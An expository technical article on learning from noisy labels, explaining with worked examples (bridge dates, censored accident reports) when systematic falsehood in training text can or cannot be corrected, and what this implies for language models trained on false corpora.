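# When systematic falsehood in training data cannot be corrected

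## What recovering the truth from false data means

Learning from noisy labels is the branch of machine learning that studies what a learner can work out when some of the answers in its training data are wrong. Researchers developed it mostly for sorting images, where hired annotators and automatic tools mislabel some of the pictures. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have the same problem because they learn from very large collections of text, some of which is false. The harm depends on the amount of false text and on whether the errors are consistent with one another.

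Suppose 100 documents each give a year for the opening of a certain bridge. The bridge opened in 1931, and 30 of the documents give that year. In a scattered corpus, the other 70 are spread over twenty wrong years, with three or four documents for each. In a uniform corpus, all 70 give 1934.

A reader who has only the scattered corpus would correctly pick 1931, because no more than four documents support any other year. Even in this easy case, the reader must assume that people who get the date wrong have no reason to settle on the same wrong date. Otherwise, 1931 might be a common mistake, and the true date might be one that only a few documents give.

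With the uniform corpus, the same reader picks 1934 and is wrong. Seventy documents give 1934 and 30 give 1931. The reader would see this split if 1931 were true and 70 documents shared an error, or if 1934 were true and 30 documents shared an error. Assuming that errors do not agree does not help, because a large block of documents agrees on an error whichever year is right.

Random falsehood consists of errors that vary from document to document and that nobody could predict from the question. Systematic falsehood follows a pattern, so many documents give the same false answer to the same question.

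### Notation

Write $X$ for the question, $Y$ for the true answer and $\tilde{Y}$ for the stated answer, the one that a given document contains. Noisy-label theory uses the terms "clean label" for $Y$ and "noisy label" for $\tilde{Y}$. Two lists of probabilities go with each question $x$:

$$\eta_i(x) = P(Y=i \mid X=x), \qquad \tilde{\eta}_j(x) = P(\tilde{Y}=j \mid X=x).$$

The clean list $\eta$ describes the truth, and the observed list $\tilde{\eta}$ describes the documents. For a settled fact, the clean list has a 1 at the true answer and zeros elsewhere. It has more than one nonzero entry only when the question leaves the answer open, such as when a photograph is too blurred to show whether the animal is a dog or a wolf.

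The transition matrix connects the two lists. Its entry $T_{ij}(x) = P(\tilde{Y}=j \mid Y=i, X=x)$ is the probability that a document records the true answer $i$ as the stated answer $j$, so each row belongs to one true answer and adds up to 1. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, write the link as a matrix equation, which for a single stated answer comes to

$$\tilde{\eta}_j(x) = \sum_i \eta_i(x)\, T_{ij}(x).$$

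For the bridge, only the 1931 term of this sum is nonzero, so the proportions in the documents are the 1931 row of the matrix. In the scattered corpus, that row has 0.30 at 1931 and averages 0.035 across the twenty wrong years. In the uniform corpus, it has 0.30 at 1931 and 0.70 at 1934. Someone who knew the whole matrix could find the row that matches the documents and learn the true year from it, but an ordinary reader has only the one row and doesn't know which year it belongs to.

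### Identifiability

A quantity is identifiable when the distribution of the observed data fixes it uniquely, so that unlimited data would be enough to determine it. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) defines this formally for noisy labels. The unknowns for a given question are the transition matrix and the clean probabilities. They are identifiable if any two settings of them that differ by more than a renaming of the answers produce different distributions of observed answers.

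A yes-or-no example from the same paper fails this test. Suppose 70% of the stated answers are "yes". One explanation is that the true answer is certainly yes and documents get it wrong 30% of the time. Another is that yes has a probability of only 0.7, and documents turn a true yes into "no" 10% of the time and a true no into "yes" 23.3% of the time. The expected share of "yes" answers is then $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.233 \times 0.3$, which is again 0.70. Yes is more likely than no under both explanations, but the data fit a third equally well, in which the true answer is certainly no and 70% of the documents reverse it.

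Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, work through a case where three possible answers appear in 25%, 45% and 30% of the observations. One transition matrix that fits these figures gives the second answer a 59% chance of being true, and another gives it 70%.

If the matrix can take any values, every answer fits every corpus, because one can always suppose that the answer is true and that its row of the matrix equals the observed proportions. Recovering the truth therefore requires combining the data with some restriction on how errors arise, and most of the disagreement in this field is about which restrictions are believable. The restriction need not specify the whole matrix. For example, a reader can date the bridge from the scattered corpus by assuming only that the true year is more common than any single false one, without learning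 the error rate.

More data would reveal the true year in the scattered corpus but not in the uniform one. Ten documents from the scattered corpus would contain the true year about three times, and a wrong year might tie with it by chance. Ten thousand would contain the true year about 3,000 times and each wrong year about 350 times, which is enough to remove the doubt. Ten thousand documents from the uniform corpus would contain 1934 about 7,000 times and the true year about 3,000 times. The reader would then know the 70% figure to within about one percentage point, but would be no closer to knowing when the bridge opened.

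Economists have made this distinction for decades. Manski, in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, traces it to Tjalling Koopmans, who distinguished cases where inference "even from an infinite number of observations is suspect". According to Manski, more data of the same kind cannot solve an identification problem, though stronger assumptions can ease it. Data of a different kind can also ease it, such as a few answers that someone has checked against the world.

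### Kinds of error

How believable a restriction is depends on what produced the errors. The kinds below run roughly from the easiest to correct to the hardest.

Random errors don't depend on the true answer or anything else. For example, a volunteer typing up quiz answers might sometimes lose her place and enter a letter at random. How often she does this is the only number needed to describe the whole transition matrix.

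Class-dependent errors depend on the true answer. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (Berthon, Han and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person sorting photographs, who will mistake a dog for a cat more often than for a boat. The rows of the matrix are now uneven, but the same matrix holds for every photograph, so anything learned about the errors on some photographs applies to the rest.

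With instance-dependent errors, the error rate depends on the question, so a matrix estimated on some questions may not hold for others. Berthon and colleagues give the example of poor-quality pictures, which are mislabeled more often than sharp ones. Under censorship, similarly, a newspaper can be accurate about football and false about the government, so a perfect record on football scores is little evidence of its error rate on politics.

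There is evidence that errors in ordinary datasets often depend on the item being labelled. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports a statistical test on Clothing1M, a widely used set of clothing pictures, which rejected the hypothesis that the errors were independent of the item. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-Dependent Label Noise* calls that independence assumption "clearly invalid in complex real-world scenarios". The Clothing1M test covers only pictures. Errors in political text probably depend on the subject too, but this is an inference from how censors work.

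Copied errors can occur alongside any of these. If ten recipe websites list the same wrong oven temperature because nine of them copied the tenth, they provide only one independent report. The transition matrix describes one document at a time and cannot show this, so a learner also needs to know how errors in different documents are related. Liu and colleagues prove that several stated answers per question can reveal the error rates, but they assume conditional independence, which the recipe sites completely violate. Conditional independence means that once the true answer is known, one source's error gives no information about another's.

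Deleting documents can make a dataset misleading without adding a false statement that could be corrected. If a restaurant owner removes the one-star reviews from his website, every remaining review may be honest, but together they give a false impression of the restaurant, and the reviews that would have corrected that impression are gone.

### How a language model learns from a corpus

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a language model. They first collect text and remove duplicates and some harmful material. In pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjust it to predict them. This produces a base model, which continues text following the patterns in its corpus. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers users. They may train it further on chosen examples or reward answers that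 human raters like. For mathematics and code, they can also reward answers that a program has checked. These checks add information from outside the corpus, but no program can check what happened at a demonstration.

Pretraining has a precise target. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe it as estimating a probability distribution over text. The standard objective is to minimise the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over the training text, where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to a passage $x$. Applied to the uniform bridge corpus, with $q$ for the probability that the model puts on 1934 and $1-q$ for the rest, on 1931, this loss is

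$$L(q) = -0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q),$$

and it is smallest at $q = 0.7$, where it equals about 0.61 (in natural logarithms). A model that put 99% on the true year would have a loss of about 3.23, more than five times as high. On this question taken alone, the objective penalises the model for being right. Whether a model can still do better by drawing on everything else in its corpus is a separate matter, and one for experiment.

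Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, ran a small version of the contradictory case. They invented 2,000 people and wrote biographies for them. For half of the people, a second biography contradicted the first on one fact, such as the university attended. They continued pretraining an older model, GPT-2 XL, on all the biographies, and trained a comparison copy without the contradicting ones. They measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability, at each layer of both copies. Entropy was similar in the two copies until layer 40. After that, it fell towards 0 in the comparison copy and rose towards 1 in the copy trained on contradictions, as probability moved onto the competing answers.

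Kalai and colleagues accept that base models may replicate factual errors in their training corpus, and they say that post-training reduces some of these, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their theorems do not cover a corpus that contains errors. The proofs assume an error-free corpus and show that a base model will still generate falsehoods. They discuss false corpora only informally, in one paragraph headed "Garbage in, Garbage out".

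### Where the comparison with labels is loose

Noisy-label theory assumes a dataset in which somebody has labeled each item. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining data have no "true/false" labels attached and that the model gets only examples of fluent language. A document may answer many questions or none, quote a false claim to refute it, or be a chapter of a novel. Somebody has to decide what a document asserts before it can be treated as giving an answer, and the theory assumes this has already been done.

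The output differs too, since a classifier returns one answer per item, which is right or wrong, while a language model returns probabilities. After training on the uniform corpus, a language model might still put 30% on 1931, the true year, and a prompt worded like the minority documents could make it answer with that year. "Recovering the truth" could then mean that the true answer is the most probable one, or only that it has a larger share of the probability than it had of the corpus. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) measures the share, using a test on which a model that only copied training frequencies would score exactly 50%.

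Models also don't simply reproduce the frequency of words. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared one-word answers from 105 models across 96 categories. The models' most common answer was also the most frequent candidate word in general text in only 14 categories. Its average share of the answers was 63%, but would have been 12% if the models had sampled words by their frequency. These figures do not refute the account of pretraining above, because a word's general frequency is a poor measure of how often documents use it to answer a particular question. They are, however, a reason not to predict a model's answers by counting words.

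The comparison is weakest for political claims that are slanted without being false. One reporter may write that the police restored order and another that they broke up a march, and both can be accurate about the same event. DynamicQA, a dataset of real-world facts that Pham and colleagues also used, divides facts into those that stay fixed, those that change over time, and disputable ones that vary with viewpoint. The notation fits fixed facts, and changing facts once the question includes a date, but a disputable fact has no single $Y$ to recover. A corpus that uses only one side's wording can still bias a model on a disputable fact, even if the text contains no wrong answers.

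## Random errors and errors that depend only on the true answer

The easiest errors to correct are those that affect every document with the same probability, whatever the question and whatever the true answer. Take a yes-or-no question, and suppose that each document has a probability $\rho$ of reversing the truth, independently of the others. A document then gives "yes" in two cases: the answer is yes and the document has it right, or the answer is no and the document has it wrong. With $\eta$ for the probability that yes is true and $\tilde\eta$ for the share of documents that give it,

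$$\tilde\eta = (1-\rho)\,\eta + \rho\,(1-\eta) = \rho + (1-2\rho)\,\eta .$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$\tilde\eta - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\rho)\left(\eta - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The left side is the margin by which the documents favour yes, and the bracket on the right is the same margin in clean data. If $\rho$ is below one half, the multiplier $1-2\rho$ is positive, so the two margins have the same sign and the documents favour the right answer. At $\rho = 0.4$ the multiplier is 0.2, and an answer that is certainly true appears in 60% of the documents. At $\rho = 0.5$ the multiplier is zero, and the documents split evenly whatever the truth is.

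A smaller margin takes more documents to detect. Random variation in an observed share shrinks with the square root of the number of documents, so a margin one fifth as large needs 25 times as many. The number of documents needed grows as $1/(1-2\rho)^2$, where $\rho$ is the error rate. This factor reaches 2,500 at an error rate of 49%.

### Learning a rule from noisy examples

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved the corresponding result for a learner who wants a general rule. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller's luggage. Some searches give the wrong result because the official overlooks a stash or somebody has hidden contraband in an innocent person's bag. Even the true rule conflicts with these results, so the official can't discard a rule over a single conflict, as would be possible if every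 search were accurate. Angluin and Laird instead have the official choose the rule with the fewest conflicts.

A rule that is wrong about a fraction $r$ of travellers conflicts with a fraction $\rho + (1-2\rho)r$ of the search results. At $\rho = 0.4$, the true rule conflicts with 40% of them, a rule that is wrong about one traveller in ten conflicts with 42%, and a rule that is wrong about half the travellers conflicts with 50%. The errors shrink the differences between the rules' conflict rates but don't change their order.

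Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a number of examples that is enough to pick a good rule:

$$m \;\geq\; \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2 (1-2\rho)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate rules, $\varepsilon$ is the error that the learner will tolerate and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure. Angluin and Laird's official wants to be right about 80% of travellers and 98% sure of getting such a rule. With 1,000 candidate rules, the formula asks for about 14,400 searches at $\rho = 0.4$, compared with about 576 as $\rho$ approaches zero. Laird later found a bound that grows more slowly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but no method can escape the cost of the noise. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower limit that contains the same factor $1/(1-2\rho)^2$, and it holds even for a learner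 with a quantum computer and quantum data.

The official does not need to know the error rate $\rho$. On average, the true rule conflicts with a fraction $\rho$ of the results and every worse rule conflicts with more, so the lowest conflict rate on the list is an estimate of $\rho$. Angluin and Laird turn this into a procedure that tries upper limits on $\rho$ of 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, with a larger sample each time, and stops when the best rule's conflict rate is safely below the limit. The procedure assumes that the true rule is on the list and that $\rho$ is below one half.

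The errors need not be accidental. Diochnos also considers an adversary who gets a chance to change each label with probability $\rho$ and can choose whether to use it. Learning is statistically no harder in that case than with random flips, because the adversary still cannot choose which labels they get a chance to change. An adversary who can also replace the examples is much more dangerous, because they can concentrate all the false examples on a single subject. Against that adversary, no learner can guarantee an error rate below 10% once about 9% of the examples are corrupt.

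### Many possible answers

With more than two possible answers, the truth can survive a large majority of errors. Let there be $K$ answers, and let the errors spread evenly over the $K-1$ wrong ones. The true answer to a settled question then has a share of $1-\rho$ and each wrong answer has $\rho/(K-1)$. The truth leads whenever

$$\rho < \frac{K-1}{K},$$

and the multiplier on the clean margin changes from $1-2\rho$ to $1-\rho K/(K-1)$. In the scattered bridge corpus, with its 21 candidate years and 70% errors, the multiplier is 0.265, which is the true year's lead over the average wrong one. The true year would keep a slight lead with 95% errors, at 5% of the documents against 4.75% for each rival.

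Several papers prove that this threshold applies to neural networks. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proved it for training objectives with a particular symmetry. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) showed that below the threshold, a network trained without any correction for the errors can approach the best possible accuracy as its data grow. This is because evenly scattered errors don't change which answer is most probable, a fact that *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) also relies on.

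Above the threshold, the true answer is the least common one, but someone who knows the error rate can still identify it. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) finds that, with three possible answers, the clean probabilities can be recovered at every error rate except exactly two thirds. At 90% errors, for example, the true answer appears in 10% of the documents and each false one in 45%, so a reader who knows the rate should choose the least common answer.

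All these thresholds depend on the errors being evenly scattered. When some false answers are more common than others, the total error rate matters less than the share of the most common one. *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) states that, for its own training method, the true answer must remain more common than any single false one. The uniform bridge corpus fails this condition, although it has the same 70% error rate as the scattered corpus.

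### Majority voting by generative models

A setting called temperature controls how a language model chooses among continuations of a text. At a temperature of 1, the model samples in proportion to the probabilities it has learned. Near 0, it almost always takes the most probable continuation, which amounts to a vote among the people who wrote its training data.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with chess. They drew on about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They gave the models neither the rules of chess nor the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500. Each model then received a rating based on 300 games against the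 chess program Stockfish.

At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of roughly 1450 to 1500, and the model trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. Both were better than every player they had learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not beat the best players it had learned from.

The gain depended on the low temperature. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of their set-up, a model sampling at a temperature of 1 cannot outperform the best player in its data, because its results are an average over all the players. Voting does better when the players blunder in different positions, since the good move then gets more votes than any single blunder. Consistent with this, lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average,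 but by more than 5 points in some positions.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because stronger players' moves are less varied, so voting cancels out fewer errors. They found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated groups. Their explanation is plausible, but the chess results alone do not establish it, because they could measure variety only in positions that many games shared, mostly near the beginning or the end, and the chess comparison did not vary it separately from skill.

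A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used data closer to factual text. It created a network of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about them. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and had a randomly chosen wrong belief about each of the rest. GPT-2, trained on paragraphs from 100 such experts, answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0, but its accuracy at temperature 1 stayed close to that of a single expert. The number of experts mattered because each one repeated the same mistakes across paragraphs, so more text from the same few experts would not have made the errors more independent.

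Abreu and colleagues caution that real non-experts "often share their misconceptions about a topic". Voting cannot remove a misconception that most voters hold, and it can make the error more frequent. A model that had learned the exact proportions of the uniform bridge corpus would give the true year 30% of the time at a temperature of 1, but at a temperature near 0 it would give the false year every time.

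### When true and false claims have different error rates

A majority vote can also fail when errors run mostly in one direction, but the truth may still be recoverable. Suppose a government dislikes news of factory accidents. Newspapers print reports that confirm or deny rumours of accidents, some true and some invented. When a rumour is true, 60% of the reports deny it, and when it is invented, 10% confirm it. These two rates are the same for every factory, so the error is class-dependent.

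Write $\rho_1$ for the rate at which reports deny real accidents and $\rho_0$ for the rate at which they confirm invented ones. If a rumour has a probability $\eta$ of being true, the expected share of reports that confirm it is

$$\tilde\eta = (1-\rho_1)\,\eta + \rho_0\,(1-\eta),$$

and solving for $\eta$ gives

$$\eta = \frac{\tilde\eta - \rho_0}{1-\rho_1-\rho_0}.$$

Only 40% of the reports about a real accident confirm it, so a majority vote would reject every real accident. The formula gives $(0.4-0.1)/(1-0.6-0.1) = 1$, which is correct. For an invented accident, 10% of the reports confirm it and the formula gives 0. The dividing line is now 25% instead of 50%, and a reader who knows the two error rates can sort every rumour correctly given enough reports.

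As with random flips, the correction requires more data. The confirmed share is 30 percentage points higher for real accidents than for invented ones, compared with 100 under perfect reporting, so telling them apart takes roughly $1/0.3^2$, or 11, times as much data. The correction also requires reasonably accurate error rates. A reader who wrongly put $\rho_1$ at 0.5 would give an accident that certainly happened a probability of only 0.75.

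### Anchor points

An anchor point is a question $x$ whose true answer is certain, meaning that $P(Y=i \mid X=x) = 1$ for some answer $i$ (Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2021, *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*). The observed proportions of answers to that question equal the transition matrix's row for answer $i$.

Suppose a reader lives beside a factory that burned down and finds that 40% of the reports about it confirm the fire. She also knows that a second factory named in the rumours never existed, and finds that 10% of the reports about it confirm an accident. From the first case she learns that $\rho_1$ is 0.6, and from the second that $\rho_0$ is 0.1. Because these error rates are the same for every factory, she can use them to judge rumours about places she has never visited.

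Often nobody can supply anchor points, so the usual method picks them from the noisy data. It treats the rumour with the highest confirmed share as certainly true and the one with the lowest as certainly false. With unlimited reports and the rates above, these shares would be 40% and 10%, and the method would work. With limited reports, it can go badly wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 real accidents with 100 reports each. The confirmed share will typically vary by about five points either way, and the highest of the thousand will probably be around 55%. The method would then estimate that newspapers deny only 45% of real accidents, when the true rate is 60%.

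Machine-learning systems usually have too few labels for each item to calculate the proportion of each answer by counting, so they must predict the proportions instead. Zhang and colleagues point out that neural networks tend to be overconfident in these predictions, especially after training on noisy labels. Their method avoids this step by fitting the matrix and the clean probabilities together. Among the solutions that fit the data, it selects the one whose predictions for different items are furthest apart. They prove that this converges on the right matrix if anchor points exist for every answer, even though the method doesn't have to find them.

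De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, present what they believe are the first guarantees for a limited amount of data. Their method replaces the single most extreme item with a group. For each possible answer, it learns to select a group of items in which that stated answer is as common as possible, subject to a minimum size. It then counts the stated answers in the group and uses their proportions as the row of the matrix. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in every entry of the row is at most

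$$C\,(R + \epsilon) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(K/\delta)}{m}} .$$

Here $m$ is the number of items in the group and $K$ is the number of possible answers. $R$ is the smallest share of items with a different true answer that any group of the required size could contain, and $\epsilon$ measures how far the selected group falls short of the best one. $C$ is 2 divided by the difference between how often the stated answer appears when it is true and how often it appears when it is false. In the accident example this difference is 0.3, so $C$ is about 6.7. With 10,000 reports in the group and 95% confidence, the square-root term is about 0.027.

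Choosing the group size is a compromise, because a smaller group can be purer but leaves fewer items to count. If no question has a certain answer, $R$ never falls to zero, and some bias remains however much data there is. The method can still be useful if the bias is small.

The improvement over the older method is largest when each item has many features. De Juan and colleagues show that the error in predicting proportions at a single item can shrink as slowly as $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ describes how smoothly the proportions vary. With ten features and $\alpha = 1$, halving this error takes 4,096 times as much data, while halving the square-root term takes four times as much. The guarantee covers only class-dependent error, so it would not protect a reader whose newspapers treated some subjects differently.

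### Conditions for a unique solution

Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, worked out when the noisy data alone are enough, without anchor points or knowledge of the error rates. They were interested in detectors that help monitor nuclear material by distinguishing neutrons from gamma rays. No laboratory can collect a pure sample of neutrons for training, because the events that release neutrons also release gamma rays.

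Their analysis uses contamination, the share of items with a given stated answer for which that answer is wrong. This differs from the error rates above. Suppose 100 reports about real accidents include 40 confirmations and 60 denials, and 100 reports about invented accidents include 10 confirmations and 90 denials. Then 10 of the 50 confirmations are wrong, so their contamination is 20%, and 60 of the 150 denials are wrong, so theirs is 40%.

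One condition is that the two contamination levels add up to less than 1, which means that a claim is more likely to be true if a report confirms it than if a report denies it. Here the levels add up to 0.6. Blanchard and colleagues describe the condition as requiring, in a certain sense, that most labels are correct on average. The condition is weak, since one level can be close to 1 if the other is small enough.

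The other condition is mutual irreducibility: neither true group is a mixture that includes the other. Suppose that 10% of the rumours of real accidents looked exactly like a typical sample of invented ones. A learner could not tell whether that 10% belonged there or had been put there by errors. The condition rules this out, and it holds if some kinds of rumour are almost certain to be true and others almost certain to be false, even if many kinds are doubtful.

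Without this condition, the confirmed shares of 40% and 10% could also come from accurate reports about two kinds of rumour, one true 40% of the time and the other 10%, or from a mix of error and real uncertainty. Blanchard and colleagues show that their conditions pick out the explanation with the most contamination, which they call maximal denoising. They also prove that a method must choose this same explanation if it handles every pair of distinct observed groups, treats the two answers alike, responds smoothly to changes in contamination and recovers the same true groups after slight further mixing.

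Mutual irreducibility is easy to accept for settled facts. An accident either happened or did not, so real and invented accidents do not overlap if the learner can tell which accident each report is about. The assumption is stronger when the learner has only general features, such as the region and the type of factory.

Blanchard and colleagues also tried to estimate contamination. In one test they mislabelled pictures of the handwritten digits 3 and 8, contaminating one label by 10% and the other by 25%. A method based on the extremes of the predicted proportions, using the 1st and 99th percentiles instead of the minimum and maximum, gave estimates of 10.7% and 5.6%. A second method, based on the trade-off between the classifier's two kinds of mistake, gave 13.3% and 25.7%. Recovery is possible in theory in both cases, but only the second method came near the right answer for both labels.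 Other researchers have reported better results with the first method when they predicted the proportions differently.

### The mirror-image solution

Requiring total contamination to be less than 1 excludes a solution that fits the data perfectly. In the accident reports, that solution swaps all the real accidents with the invented ones.

| | First reading | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Rumours that 40% of reports confirm | True | False |
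| Rumours that 10% of reports confirm | False | True |
| Share of reports that deny a real accident ($\rho_1$) | 60% | 90% |
| Share of reports that confirm an invented accident ($\rho_0$) | 10% | 40% |
| Sum of the two error rates | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Both readings predict the same reports. For a rumour with a 40% confirmed share, putting the mirror-image rates into the recovery formula gives $(0.4-0.4)/(1-0.9-0.4) = 0$, so the accident that was certain under the first reading is certainly an invention under the second. In general, the mirror image replaces $\rho_1$ with $1-\rho_0$ and $\rho_0$ with $1-\rho_1$. If the error rates in one reading add up to less than 1, those in the other add up to more than 1. The same is true of the contamination levels, so Blanchard and colleagues' condition always keeps one reading and rejects the other. That choice rests on an assumption that further reports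 of the same kind cannot test.

Random flips have the same ambiguity. Angluin and Laird note that when the error rate is above one half, the examples still contain information about the true rule, but "it is equally information about the complement", meaning the opposite rule with a smaller error rate. Their method would then choose the opposite rule and report a low error rate for it.

In noisy-label theory, this is not a failure of identifiability, because the formal definition ignores differences that amount to renaming the answers. That makes sense for a system that sorts pictures into two piles, since a person can look at one picture from each pile and attach the right names. But a reader who wants to know which accidents happened needs the right names. She could get them in a similar way, by checking one case independently. If she knows that one accident with a 40% confirmed share happened,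 she can rule out the mirror image for all the others too, provided that the same error rates apply to them.

Logic sometimes rules out the mirror image without a check. Angluin and Laird observe that a learner might in principle detect the reversal when the opposite of a candidate rule is not a candidate. Suppose 21 claims each give a different year for the bridge's opening, and one claim has a high confirmed share while the other 20 have a low one. The mirror image would make 20 of the years correct, which is impossible because the bridge opened only once. Logic doesn't rule out the mirror image for rumours about accidents at separate factories, because any number of them could be true.

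## Errors that depend on the subject

The corrections in the previous section work only if the same error rates apply to every question. Class-dependent models make this assumption and, as *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) puts it, "ignore the properties of individual examples". Political control makes error rates vary by subject, so a newspaper might report factory accidents honestly but deny every strike.

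In the yes-or-no example from Liu and colleagues, the same documents fitted either a certain yes with a 30% error rate or a probable yes with a 10% error rate. If the errors were class-dependent, a single anchor point, here another question whose true answer is certainly yes, could show which explanation is right. Documents would answer "yes" to that question 70% of the time if the error rate is 30%, and 90% of the time if it is 10%. But if each question has its own error rates, the anchor point gives no information about the original question.

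For $m$ yes-or-no questions, the documents supply $m$ observed shares. With class-dependent errors, there are $m+2$ unknowns, made up of the $m$ clean probabilities and two shared error rates. Two anchor points reduce this to $m$. If errors can vary freely between questions, each question has its own clean probability and its own two error rates, so there are $3m$ unknowns, and an anchor point helps only with the question it belongs to.

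*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) turned this into a proof that anchor points are not enough. The construction has three kinds of question, which could be rumours that are always true, always false, or uncertain. Suppose two thirds of the uncertain rumours are true, and newspapers deny a quarter of the true ones and never confirm a false one. Newspapers then confirm half of the uncertain rumours. They also confirm half if only one third are true, and they confirm a quarter of the false ones and never deny a true one. A reader should believe these rumours in the first case and disbelieve them in the second, but cannot tell the two cases apart from any number of reports.

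Im and Grigas conclude that every learner has some situation in which its error rate exceeds the best possible one by at least $\rho/16$, where $\rho$ is an upper limit on the sum of the two error rates at any question. The sum is only 0.25 in the example above, so the result can hold even when most reports are true. It requires real uncertainty, though, because if each rumour were a separate settled question with many reports of its own, a 25% error rate would leave the truth with a clear majority.

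Errors can therefore depend on the subject without doing lasting harm. If documents are wrong about football 10% of the time and about chemistry 40% of the time, most documents are still right about both. Lasting harm begins with questions where the true answer is no longer the most common one.

### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues measure this lead with a quantity called relative signal strength. At a question $x$ it is

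$$\mathcal{M}(x) = \min_j \frac{\max_i \tilde\eta_i(x) - \tilde\eta_j(x)}{\max_i \eta_i(x) - \eta_j(x)},$$

where $\eta$ is the clean list of probabilities, $\tilde\eta$ is the observed list, and $0/0$ counts as infinity. For each answer $j$, the numerator is how far $j$ falls behind the most common stated answer. The denominator is how far $j$ falls behind the most probable true answer. The minimum picks out the answer for which the documents do worst compared with clean data.

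Zhu and colleagues give small examples with three possible answers:

| Clean probabilities | Observed shares | Relative signal strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.7, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.7, 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 0.05, 0.7, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.67 |

In the top row, the second answer is certainly true. In the documents, it leads the first answer by 0.3 and the third by 0.5, compared with a lead of 1 in clean data, so the strength is 0.3. In the next row, all the documents give the third answer. It trails the most common stated answer by 0 in the documents and the true answer by 1 in clean data, so the strength is $0/1 = 0$.

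The last two rows show that observed shares can be closer to the clean ones overall and still give a weaker signal. The shares in the bottom row are much closer by a standard measure, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.03, compared with 0.32 in the row above. But the signal is slightly weaker in the bottom row because the leading answer has a smaller advantage over its nearest rival.

In the scattered bridge corpus, 30% of the documents give 1931 and no more than 4% give any one wrong year, so the strength is 0.26. In the uniform corpus, it is 0. The strength is zero whenever the most common stated answer differs from the one most likely to be true, however large the false answer's lead.

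For yes-or-no questions the definition reduces to

$$\mathcal{M}(x) = \max\left\{\frac{\tilde\eta(x)-\tfrac12}{\eta(x)-\tfrac12},\; 0\right\}.$$

With random flips at rate $\rho$ below one half, this is the multiplier $1-2\rho$ from the previous section.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, when every question has a settled answer, the signal is positive everywhere if and only if the transition matrix is diagonally dominant at every question. Diagonal dominance means that, whatever the true answer is, documents state it more often than any single false answer.

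Much of the research on instance-dependent error assumes something like this. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) allows error rates to differ between items but assumes diagonal dominance. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) makes a weaker assumption for yes-or-no questions, that the two error rates add up to less than 100% for every question. Error rates of 60% and 10%, like those for the factory accidents, satisfy the weaker condition but not diagonal dominance. Neither condition holds for a subject on which most documents repeat an official falsehood regardless of what happened.

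### The loss that no learner can avoid

Suppose that each question has $K$ possible answers and that the signal strength exceeds some level $\kappa$ at all but a share $\varepsilon$ of questions. Let $R(\hat f)$ be the share of questions that a learner gets wrong after seeing $n$ documents, and let $R(f^*)$ be the share that the best possible rule gets wrong. Zhu and colleagues prove that

$$\inf_{\hat f}\,\sup\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(\hat f) - R(f^*)\right] \;\geq\; \frac{K-1}{K}\,\varepsilon + \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac1n}\right).$$

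The supremum is taken over every situation that fits the description and the infimum over every learner, so even the best learner has extra error at least this large in some situation. The $\Omega$ term, which is at least a constant times the expression in brackets, shrinks as the number of documents grows, but the term $\frac{K-1}{K}\varepsilon$ does not.

The proof puts the whole share $\varepsilon$ on one question. Every document gives answer 1 to that question, and the true answer is equally likely to be any of the $K$ possibilities. The documents are identical in all $K$ cases, so any learner is wrong with probability $(K-1)/K$. This is one half for a yes-or-no question and about 95% for a question about a bridge with 21 candidate years.

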